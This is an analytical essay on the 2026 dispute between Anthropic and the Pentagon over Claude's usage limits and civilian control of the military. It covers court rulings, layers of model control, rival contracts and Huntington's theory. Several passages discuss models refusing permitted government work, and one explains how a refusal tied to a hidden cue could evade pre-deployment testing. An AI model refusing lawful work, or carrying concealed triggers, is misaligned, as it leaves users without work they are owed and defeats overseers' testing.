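# Do Safety Limits Built into AI Models Conflict with Civilian Control of the Military?

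## Civilian control of the military and the dispute over Claude

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected leaders, whom voters can remove, and the officials they appoint decide whether and how a state uses force. Generals may advise, and may think a decision foolish, but they do not make it. For most of the principle's history, the worry behind it was that the army would seize power or run wars as it liked.

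Since early 2026, Americans have been arguing about the principle of civilian control because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Anthropic sold its AI model, Claude, to the US armed forces on condition that they not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted both conditions removed, and when Anthropic kept them, it excluded the company. The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are both civilians, but Hegseth invoked the other half of the principle, which is that the civilians who decide must be the ones with a public mandate.

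### Who commands, and who checks the commander

The US Constitution makes the President commander in chief. Orders go from the President to the Secretary of Defense, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, and then to the officers who lead the combatant commands. Each command is responsible for a region or for a function such as cyber operations. The legal power to direct forces through this chain is called command authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, advise the President and the Secretary but do not command forces in the field.

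Congress also has power over the armed forces. It raises them, funds them (for an army, for no more than two years at a time) and makes the rules that govern them, so it can ban a type of weapon or refuse to pay for it. It has done little of this on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that lawmakers have required the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons and to notify Congress when it changes its policy on those weapons. As of the report, they had passed no legislation on how the department uses AI models or how reliable those models must be.

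Courts decide whether the President and the Secretary have acted within statutes and the Constitution, and usually give them broad discretion on military matters. Soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones.

A supplier, meaning a private company that sells technology to the government, is outside this chain of command, so no commander can give it an order. It must do what statutes and its contracts require, but otherwise it may decline to sell. The main exception is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President compel companies to accept and prioritize orders for national defence.

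### What Anthropic sold, and on what terms

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on text that answers questions and can carry out tasks by itself when given access to other software. American intelligence and defence agencies began using it in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software the military uses widely, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work that could, for example, analyze top-secret documents. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts of the same size, but by February 2026 only Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon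 threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. The article quotes a senior official conceding that the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialized government work.

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin listed as undisputed that Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work had always barred "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare." Nobody at the Pentagon had called these two limits a security risk, and its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months while they were in force and cleared it to support top-secret projects.

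By January 2026, the policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the armed forces were already using Claude for operational planning, modelling and simulation as well.

Anthropic also set out the two limits most fully in that statement. On surveillance, Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence but opposed mass surveillance inside the United States. He gave the example of records that the government can already buy without a warrant, which show where Americans go, what they read online and whom they know. Each record is nearly harmless alone, but a powerful model can combine them into a picture of each person's life, for everyone at once. Amodei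 acknowledged that some of this may be legal today, and said this was because the law had not caught up.

Amodei ruled out weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. The Pentagon similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Amodei's limit did not cover partially autonomous weapons like those now used in Ukraine, which he called vital. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might one day prove necessary, but that today's models are not reliable enough for them.

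These reasons are rather different in kind. As the product's maker, Anthropic has some claim to know whether Claude can be trusted to pick targets, but a legislature would normally decide whether the law on bought data is out of date. Anthropic also gave the Pentagon a technical reason for its position on surveillance, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but Amodei's public case rested mostly on democratic values.

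Both limits were blurry at the edges, and the Pentagon's complaint about this had merit. The same senior official told Axios that there was considerable gray area around both categories and that negotiating individual cases with a company was unworkable. If Claude picked the targets and an operator had ten seconds to approve each one, a human would still be in the loop on Amodei's wording, so the limit would not apply, though the human might add very little. The usage policy's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare," might cover it. But the argument was more about permission for the future than about any known program. The Congressional Research Service knew of no public sign that the Pentagon had put Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon.

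### The demand, the raid and the memorandum

The Pentagon made its demand in fall 2025, before the events that drew wide attention to it. It and Anthropic had begun discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, then exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March.

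By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in the operational decision chain. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy, and Anthropic says it proposed contract language disavowing any such role. Still, if Michael's account is right, the offer was a bad one for commanders, who can plan around a flat ban but would have had to involve a company executive in an operation to get an exception.

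On January 3, 2026, American special operations forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported on February 13 that they had used Claude in the operation, through Palantir. Reuters relayed the report the same day in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not verify it, and Anthropic would not comment on whether Claude was used in any particular operation.

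Accounts differ on what happened between the companies afterwards. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) quoted a senior administration official as saying that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, in a way that suggested it might not approve. The official later added that the question sounded like an objection because American forces had shot people during the raid. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael, on a podcast, described the moment as a shocking discovery of how much the department relied on one company. Anthropic denied the story, saying it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters." Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reported that the exchange took place at a regular check-in,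 where an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive.

Some conversation about the raid probably took place, but nobody outside it knows its tone. Anthropic's denial seems a little too simple. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company later gave an appeals court press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. The Pentagon's version has weaknesses too. Michael wrote that the contract terms "clearly permitted" the use, and he pointed to nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before the break, that the company had no objection. Overall, the episode is weak evidence that Anthropic interfered with an operation, though it is fairly good evidence that officials feared it could.

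The demand became general policy six days after the raid, in the AI strategy memorandum of January 9 (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and wrote that the department must use models free of usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications." He also asked for the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He judged the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than those of "imperfect alignment," meaning models that do not quite behave as people intend. Anthropic based its case on autonomous weapons on almost the opposite judgment.

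According to the undisputed chronology in court, the Pentagon had already made its demand in the fall, before the Maduro inquiry. The inquiry therefore cannot have prompted the demand, although some accounts, including the Congressional Research Service's, say it did. The raid made the existing dispute much worse.

### The break

On February 24, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply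 Claude without the limits. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a product or company from its systems and contracts on security grounds, and the government had never applied it to an American company.

Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree and offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider. He also called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They are less contradictory than he suggested, because a department that has built its classified work around one company's model but no longer trusts the company has reason both to want the model on its own terms and to want to be rid of it.

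At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." That day, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon.

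On March 3 Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes, and Anthropic received the letters on March 4. Michael's supporting memorandum cited the company's insistence on terms stricter than the law, the alleged approval role, the company's growing hostility "through the press" and its questions about the operation. On the morning of March 4 Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language, and told him the two sides were "very close." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems within 180 days. The California court dates that order March 5, while Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion dates it March 6.

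By then the United States was at war with Iran, and the phase-out meant that Claude could stay in service for months. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised on March 5 to keep supplying the models at nominal cost so that troops would not lose them during "major combat operations." Reports that the military kept using Claude in that war after the break are consistent with this arrangement. The military was vaguer in its official confirmation, acknowledging that it used advanced AI tools and saying that humans made the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

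Each side has won once in court. Judge Lin set aside one designation on August 27, and a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the other on September 25. Morse (2026) reported on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

### Who decides, what is forbidden, and how

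The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Nobody argues that the Pentagon must buy Claude. The two sides disagree about whether a supplier may attach limits of this kind to what it sells. That dispute involves several questions, which the participants tend to argue all at once.

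One question is who may decide. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company." Amodei had already written that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions." These statements are nearly the same, but the two men disagree about whether ruling out a whole category of use, before any operation exists, is a military decision or just a condition of sale. Congress could also be the one to decide, though neither man mentioned it in those sentences.

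A limit takes options away from a law-abiding commander only if it forbids something legal, and Amodei conceded that some of the surveillance at issue may be legal. It also matters whether the limit covers a fixed category of uses or requires someone's approval for a particular mission, as the telephone call Michael described would have.

The last is how the limit is enforced, the point on which the public argument has been most confused. A contract limit forbids a use but does not prevent it, while a built-in limit is enforced by the technology, for instance because the maker has trained the model to refuse. Officials spoke of Claude unexpectedly blocking military work, which would require a built-in limit. But Judge Lin found that the usage policy Anthropic would not give up was purely contractual, and the company could neither enforce it technically nor see how the Pentagon was using the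 model. An officer who breaks a contract term still gets an answer from Claude, and any legal dispute comes later, whereas a refusal by the model leaves the officer without an answer, possibly in the middle of an operation.

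## How a supplier's limits work and who can change them

A supplier can limit a model through its training, filters that run alongside it, a usage policy or contract, and the way it is installed. Only some of these limits can stop an officer mid-task, and the supplier can change only some of them once the customer has the model.

### From training to installation

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and training sets them. After the model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further by rewarding some answers and penalizing others, including answers to requests the developer thinks are dangerous. This makes the model tend to refuse such requests. The same weights produce both the refusals and every other answer, so the file contains no separate rule against a topic that someone could look up or delete. Even the supplier learns what a model will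 refuse mostly by asking it things.

A customer can change this behaviour somewhat by placing standing instructions ahead of every conversation. Changing it properly requires further training, which takes access to the model's weights and the legal right to alter them. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, argues that the Pentagon needs its contractors to grant it rights to modify military AI systems with or without their help. Suppliers of closed models like Claude do not normally grant such rights.

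A filter is a separate program, usually smaller than the model, that reads requests and answers and scores them for risk. If a score is above a set threshold, the filter can block the exchange or just record it. Whoever runs the servers can move the threshold or turn the filter off in minutes without changing the model. If the supplier runs them, the filter is its easiest way to interfere with work in progress.

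The usage policy is the supplier's list of forbidden uses, which the customer accepts along with the product. A negotiated contract can loosen or replace the policy, but neither document can block a request.

Where the model is installed determines which of the other layers the supplier can still access. If the model runs in the supplier's own cloud, the supplier can log and filter requests, swap in a new version or suspend the account. If a contractor runs a copy on a classified network with no outside connection, the supplier can do none of this. Some suppliers also send engineers with security clearances to work on site, but these engineers see only what the customer allows.

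For Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, the court records support roughly these answers:

| Layer | Who set it | Who can see it | Who can change it | Can it stop a task midway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic | Nobody directly; testers infer it from answers | Anthropic, by training a new version | Yes, if the model refuses |
| Live monitor | Anthropic | Not Anthropic, once installed | Not Anthropic, once installed | No |
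| Usage policy and contract | Anthropic, then both sides in negotiation | Both sides | Both sides, by agreement | No |
| Installation and updates | The Pentagon and its contractors | The Pentagon and its contractors | The Pentagon and its contractors | Yes, but only on their decision |

### Claude Gov on a classified network

Anthropic relaxed more than the usage policy for its national security customers. The ordinary version of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, and Anthropic says it trained Claude Gov to handle such material better. Claude Gov also lacks the live filter used on the commercial service, where Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity it considers harmful and sometimes intervene. It has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. According to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot read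 the scores, and the monitor cannot affect what the model does.

Claude Gov kept some of the ordinary training, so it could in principle refuse a request. But nothing in Judge Lin's account of the facts suggests that Anthropic had trained it to enforce the two disputed limits. Judging by that record, if an officer had asked it to help with mass surveillance, the only limits would have been a contract term and whatever general caution remained from its training.

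Emil Michael's memorandum of March 2, which set out the Pentagon's original case, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." It also warned of "drift", meaning that the model could degrade as Anthropic fed it new data. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, answered both points in sworn declarations. He said that a deployed model is static and does not learn or degrade with use. He also said that Anthropic has no back door or remote kill switch and cannot push a change into a model that is already running.

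The government struggled to show that Anthropic could change its models without consent. At a hearing on March 24, its lawyer admitted he was unaware of the Pentagon having any knowledge that Anthropic could update its products that way, and said the department was conducting an audit to find out, according to the March ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Michael later gave the appeals court a declaration listing ways Anthropic could still affect a model after delivery. One disputed point was the access of cleared Anthropic engineers. Anthropic replied that only the department can grant this access, and that the engineers use it on the department's business and under its oversight. By August the government had backed away from the claim of remote access.

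The denial seems credible even though it comes from an executive of the company. The Pentagon and its contractors controlled the networks and had months to look for a way in, so they would probably have found some trace of a working remote switch if one existed.

### What each new version brings

The government's better argument was about the next model. At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget about a real-time kill switch, because even without one the Pentagon would still be concerned that the "model is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) also quotes the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, on the "very real prospect of new red lines." Swingle added that the software might contain such restrictions without the government knowing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court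 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

According to Anthropic's own evidence, nobody can patch Claude the way a company patches ordinary software. To change it, Anthropic trains a new model, which completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon can decline the replacement, but then it keeps an ageing model, and Hegseth's January memorandum had asked for new models within 30 days of release. So the Pentagon will keep installing new versions, with whatever behaviour their maker has trained into them. The appeals court's majority accepted this reasoning and wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," as Bot Mutiny reports. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform work the department considered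 authorized and necessary.

In response, Anthropic points to testing by the Pentagon and the cloud providers, which evaluate every new version before it goes into operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

Such tests would very likely catch a model that had started refusing to plan air strikes, but they are less likely to catch rare refusals. If a new version refuses one in every thousand requests of some ordinary kind, a test of 500 such requests has only about a 39% chance of producing a refusal. If a developer deliberately tied a refusal to an unusual cue, such as the name of a particular country, testers would find it only if their requests happened to include that cue. The model might also give a poor answer without an explicit refusal, which a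 tester could easily mistake for a lack of ability.

The Pentagon's problem is therefore real, but it applies to every closed model the Pentagon buys. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic. It also told the court that Anthropic could alter a model's behaviour in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights." If so, signing the "any lawful use" clause would not have removed the risk, because the clause does not affect how the model is trained. The customer can at least learn from a supplier's refusal to sign where their values differ, which is some reason to test the supplier's next model harder. Whether Anthropic's refusal justified excluding the company is a legal question.

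### When Claude refused a government user

The court record documents one case of Claude refusing government work, and it was not military. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. This was probably because the agency often asks about dangerous pathogens, and commercial models handle such questions cautiously. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency thought anyone had introduced the restrictions maliciously or carelessly, or that it was unhappy with the fix.

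The government cited this incident repeatedly in its briefs. If it had known of a case in which Claude Gov refused a soldier, it would presumably have cited it, though a classified incident might not appear in a public file. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation.

The case still supports part of the critics' argument. Anthropic had set up a model for the general public, and the model responded to disease experts as it would to anyone. Nobody at the company had decided that the agency should not do its job, but fixing the problem still took the supplier's cooperation and some time. A unit under fire does not have that time, though a health agency usually does.

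### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI published the main clauses of its deal with the Pentagon a day after announcing it, and revised them within the week. The deal allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. Under the agreement, the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On its face, this clause forbids only what other rules already forbid. OpenAI argued that the contract holds the Pentagon to those rules as they stood at signing, even if the department later relaxed its policy.

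The revision addressed surveillance after critics pointed out that the original wording seemed to allow the use of purchased data. It bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal information, and excludes intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency unless the two sides agree to a further change. The wording comes close to the limit Anthropic had wanted, although "intentional" and the references to existing law leave its scope open to dispute.

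OpenAI also kept technical controls. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, with safety filters that it operates itself and with cleared OpenAI staff involved. It accepted the Pentagon's wording but kept controls that could, at least in principle, block a request while an officer waited. Anthropic took nearly the reverse position, insisting on a flat prohibition that it had no means of enforcing on classified networks. OpenAI's arrangement therefore gives it more opportunity to interfere in the middle of an operation than Claude Gov gave Anthropic.

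In an internal memorandum that leaked to The Information, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", according to the August order. He was writing about a rival, hours after losing the Pentagon's business to it. But his criticism had merit, because a filter processes text, and the text usually doesn't show who the people in a database are or what legal authority the user has.

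Google went further towards the Pentagon's position. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to classified use of its models for any lawful government purpose. Under the agreement, the models reportedly should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Google must also reportedly help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. This gives the government much of the control over the filters, and makes the wording on surveillance and weapons look more like a statement of intent than a limit.

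Neither company has the right to veto a particular mission. OpenAI has said it could end its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but so could most suppliers, and ending a contract does not stop an operation already under way. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with a longer list of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, to put their AI on classified networks for lawful operational use.

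### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an analyst at a defence agency has a file of location records bought from a data broker. Each record gives a phone's advertising ID, a time and a place. The analyst asks a model to work out where each phone's owner lives, works and worships, and to build a profile of every resident of an American city. Assume for now that the agency's lawyers have approved the request, whether or not it is lawful.

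Anthropic's usage policy forbids the request, since monitoring a whole city is mass surveillance on any reading. But the analyst may never have read the policy, and Anthropic cannot see the prompt, so the prohibition works only if the agency's lawyers or the contractor that runs the platform choose to apply it. OpenAI's revised contract appears to forbid the request too. Google's reported wording discourages it but leaves the decision to the government.

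On a commercial service, a filter might flag and block the request, and the supplier might suspend the account if the analyst kept trying. OpenAI's filters could do the same in its cloud if OpenAI had set them to look for this. Claude Gov's monitor would record a risk score and let the answer through. An Anthropic engineer on site might notice the project, but only if the agency had given them access to it.

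The remaining limit is the model's training, and its effect depends heavily on how a request is worded. The model may well refuse to profile every resident of the city, but it may well comply if asked to group device numbers by their location at night and match each group to the nearest address, because delivery firms and town planners need the same ordinary data task done. An analyst could phrase the request this way without intending to deceive, since people normally split such work into small technical steps. And if the model writes a program for the job, the agency can run that program every week on new data without asking the model again.

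The training can also fail by making the model refuse a request it should accept. Another analyst wants to know whether a foreign intelligence service could use the same purchased data to follow American soldiers home from their base. To find out, the analyst has to run roughly the same analysis on a few hundred soldiers that the first analyst ran on the city. The model may refuse because the request involves tracking named Americans to their homes, even though the purpose is to protect them.

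A trained refusal is harder to predict and control than the coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The lock opens only for the right code, however the operator explains the request. The people responsible for it can list in advance every condition under which it will open, test them, and give the code to whoever has the authority to use it. A trained refusal has no such list and no code. It can vary with phrasing, with what came earlier in the conversation, and sometimes between two attempts at the same question. A commander who meets one cannot order it lifted, and has to reword the request, find another tool or wait for the supplier to train a new version.

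## The case that elected leaders must decide every lawful use

A refusal that no commander can lift is a practical problem, but Pentagon officials object to suppliers' limits on principle too, including contract terms that block nothing. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Decisions to use force belong to people whom voters can remove, or whom elected leaders have appointed and can dismiss.
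2. The Constitution and statutes set the boundary of what those officials may do. Inside the boundary, the choice is theirs.
3. A supplier answers to its owners, and voters cannot remove it.
4. A supplier that forbids a lawful use therefore makes a choice that belongs to officials.
5. The military buys from many suppliers, and if each set its own limits, no commander could plan around them all.

Emil Michael made the central argument in February 2026 when he told reporters, "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply." He called it "not democratic" for one company to add policies beyond what Congress had passed, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that no company could object to individual uses, as Axios' *Hegseth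 gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported. President Trump stated the principle most formally in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which traces public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" running from the democratic process, through civilian and military leaders, to the troops.

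The argument rests largely on the claim that lawful choices belong to officials. Legislatures deliberately leave officials a great deal of discretion because nobody can write a statute for every war. Voters know whom to blame when a president orders a lawful but foolish raid. But if a raid fails because a supplier's terms barred the military from using a tool that would have helped, the president can blame the supplier, over which voters have no power.

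Michael also said that existing surveillance laws and the department's own regulations on autonomy were sufficient safeguards, but they protect the public less than he implied. The Secretary can rewrite department regulations without a vote in Congress, and in June Trump told him to update the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Premise one still holds, because the officials rewriting the regulations remain accountable.

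### What the America First Policy Institute added

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington appeals court. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) summarized its position: "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure." AFPI argues that once a company's product is integrated into national security work, the government may treat the company's conditions and claims to a veto as supply chain concerns.

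AFPI senior fellow Joel Thayer (2026) conceded in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but said it may not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." He added that a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on access creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

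AFPI accepts that a company may refuse to sell to the military at all, which narrows its argument considerably. If forbidding one lawful use takes a decision away from officials, refusing to sell takes away more, because the military then cannot use the model for anything. AFPI's real objection must therefore be to dependence, where commanders build their plans on a tool and then run into its conditions. That worry is sound for limits that a supplier adds or reinterprets later, but weaker for Anthropic's two limits, which were in the policy for Pentagon work from the start, before the department built its classified work around Claude.

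Michael responds that his predecessors should never have agreed to such terms. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that the Biden officials who signed the first Anthropic deals were "asleep at the wheel." New leaders are entitled to want different terms, and they can seek them by ending a contract. But the $200 million agreement dates from July 2025, six months into Trump's term.

### Missiles, bombers and models

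Semafor reported that the military considers Claude to be like any other technology or weapon it buys, and believes the military should decide how to use it. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, gave examples to support this comparison in The Washington Times (2026). Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers at its Willow Run plant during the Second World War and never asked to review target lists. Oshkosh Defense, which makes the military's armoured Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, does not comment on where the army drives it. Nobody asks the mechanic who tunes a fighter jet to approve its flight path. Peter Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* opposed the Pentagon's threats but agreed that Raytheon does not choose targets for its missiles and Lockheed Martin does not choose missions for its planes.

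This describes custom mostly correctly, although Ford is an awkward example. In 1940 Henry Ford refused to build Rolls-Royce aircraft engines for Britain, which was at war, and Packard took the order instead. But Ford was choosing his customer, and he did not tell the US Army how it could use its bombers.

The comparison fits Anthropic less well, because its flat bans involved no review of target lists. A closer parallel would be a truck maker that sold to the army on condition that the army never use the trucks to, say, round up civilians. Leamer gives no example of a supplier that has tried to set such terms, so he shows that they are unusual but not that they are improper.

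Weapons makers do set technical limits, and everyone accepts them. An aircraft's maker states the speed and load beyond which the airframe may fail. Wildeford points out that Boeing's flight control software has been tested against known failure modes and has certified tolerances, while language models are probabilistic and opaque. Amodei's limit on autonomous weapons looks rather like a maker's warning about an untested product. But a pilot who has to exceed the stated speed to escape a missile may do so and accept the risk, whereas a contract limit leaves the military no such choice. The aircraft comparison therefore supports Anthropic's right to warn the Pentagon, but gives little support for a right to forbid uses. It also does little to justify the surveillance limit, which rests mostly on values.

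A missile also has no trained tendency to decline a target. Michael complained on CNBC about a "different policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution," as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. The constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes the values it trains Claude to have. By July, according to Lawfare, the government's case in California rested partly on the fear that undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality could endanger troops and civilians. This is probably the Pentagon's strongest argument, because testers can miss a preference trained into a model.

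Michael did want some limits on models, however. "We want guardrails," he told reporters in February, as long as they were tuned for military use. He objected to the supplier choosing them. Trump's June memorandum reflects the same position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of at most a year. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that observers largely read the memorandum as a response to the fight with Anthropic. Taken literally, though, it applies better to OpenAI's cloud filters than to Claude Gov.

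### Exceptions for a department of three million

Michael bases his practical case on hypotheticals that he says he put to Anthropic over three months of talks. In one, hundreds of drones attack a sleeping base at night, too many for people to fight off, but an AI-guided laser could destroy them. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic granted an exception for this case. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. He says Anthropic made the disputed request for a phone call when they discussed this scenario. He recalled telling the company, "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department."

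The drone case shows a flaw in Anthropic's limit. A laser that selects and shoots down drones by itself is a fully autonomous weapon under Amodei's wording, even though its targets have nobody aboard, so the ban was broader than the reason for it. Anthropic could have exempted defences against drones and missiles in advance, and by Michael's own account it was open to that. The missile case is less relevant to Claude, because navies have had guns that automatically track and fire on incoming missiles since about 1980, and a language model would be an odd choice for a 90-second interception.

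Wildeford worries that if every contractor does this, a "patchwork of private restrictions" will let corporate boards shape military doctrine. Suppose each mission needs ten models from ten suppliers, such as one to read satellite images and another to translate intercepted calls, and each supplier forbids a different 2% of lawful missions. The commander cannot carry out 20% of lawful missions, and the staff must read ten policies to find out which. But if the ten models can all do the same work, the limits hardly matter, because the staff can switch to a supplier that permits the mission.

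In early 2026 the Pentagon could not switch to another model because Claude was the only one on its classified networks. Adding more would solve that problem without requiring every supplier to give up its limits, and Trump's memorandum orders agencies to bring in models from several suppliers.

### Huntington's bargain

Leamer wrote that Anthropic's position undermines the principles of civilian control. The standard account of those principles for American officers is *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), Risa Brooks quotes William Rapp, a former commandant of the Army War College, who wrote that soldiers "have been raised on Huntingtonian logic" since they were lieutenants.

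Huntington thought that two imperatives shape any military. The functional imperative is the need to meet outside threats, and the societal imperative is the influence of the society's own ideas and institutions. *Command in the 21st Century* (Taylor, 1998) illustrates the first with the American military's adaptation to the Soviet threat after 1945, and the second with the opening of formerly male-only jobs to women. The two imperatives can conflict, and the conflict is sharper when the threat is serious and the society holds its values strongly. Huntington expected a severe conflict in Cold War America and called liberalism "the gravest domestic threat to American military security" (quoted in Classics of Strategy's *The Soldier and the State*).

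His solution depended on treating officers as members of a profession, like doctors or lawyers. A profession, he wrote, has expertise, responsibility and corporateness. An officer's expertise is the "management of violence," organizing and directing a force rather than firing a rifle. Officers are responsible to society, their client, and must not sell their skill to the highest bidder. Corporateness is the members' sense of belonging to a distinct body that sets its own standards for entry and promotion.

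Under what Huntington called objective control, civilians decide policy and grand strategy, including when to fight and for what. Officers get autonomy in operations and tactics, and in return they stay out of politics and obey whoever lawfully governs. Huntington believed this arrangement would make the military both safer for democracy and better at fighting.

Subjective control works by giving particular civilian groups more power over the military. Huntington argued that civilians never hold power as a single body. Kings and parliaments, aristocrats and merchants, and presidents and congresses have all competed for control of armies, and each could call its own power civilian control. He thought the phrase had often been a slogan in these contests. A military under subjective control comes to mirror the group that dominates it, and Huntington expected this to make it fight worse.

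### When an officer may disobey

Huntington considered obedience the highest military virtue, but he gave it limits. An officer who thinks a war politically unwise must still obey, because statesmen decide political questions. Huntington applied this rule even to the German generals who opposed Hitler's foreign policy in the 1930s.

He was more permissive about professional judgement. An officer may disobey an order that is militarily absurd and has no political purpose, such as one about where to place a battalion, because the statesman has no greater competence in such matters. An officer may also refuse an order that the statesman knows to be illegal. If the statesman claims the order is lawful and the officer doubts it, the officer should follow any court ruling on the question or, if there is none, study the law and decide.

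Moral refusal was the hardest case. Huntington did not think a soldier could hand over his conscience entirely, and wrote, "As a soldier, he owes obedience; as a man, he owes disobedience." But he expected conscience to justify disobedience only in rare, extreme cases. He made all of these exceptions for officers, who have taken on a duty to obey and can be punished for breaking it, and none for the companies that equip them.

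### Brooks's critique and the replies

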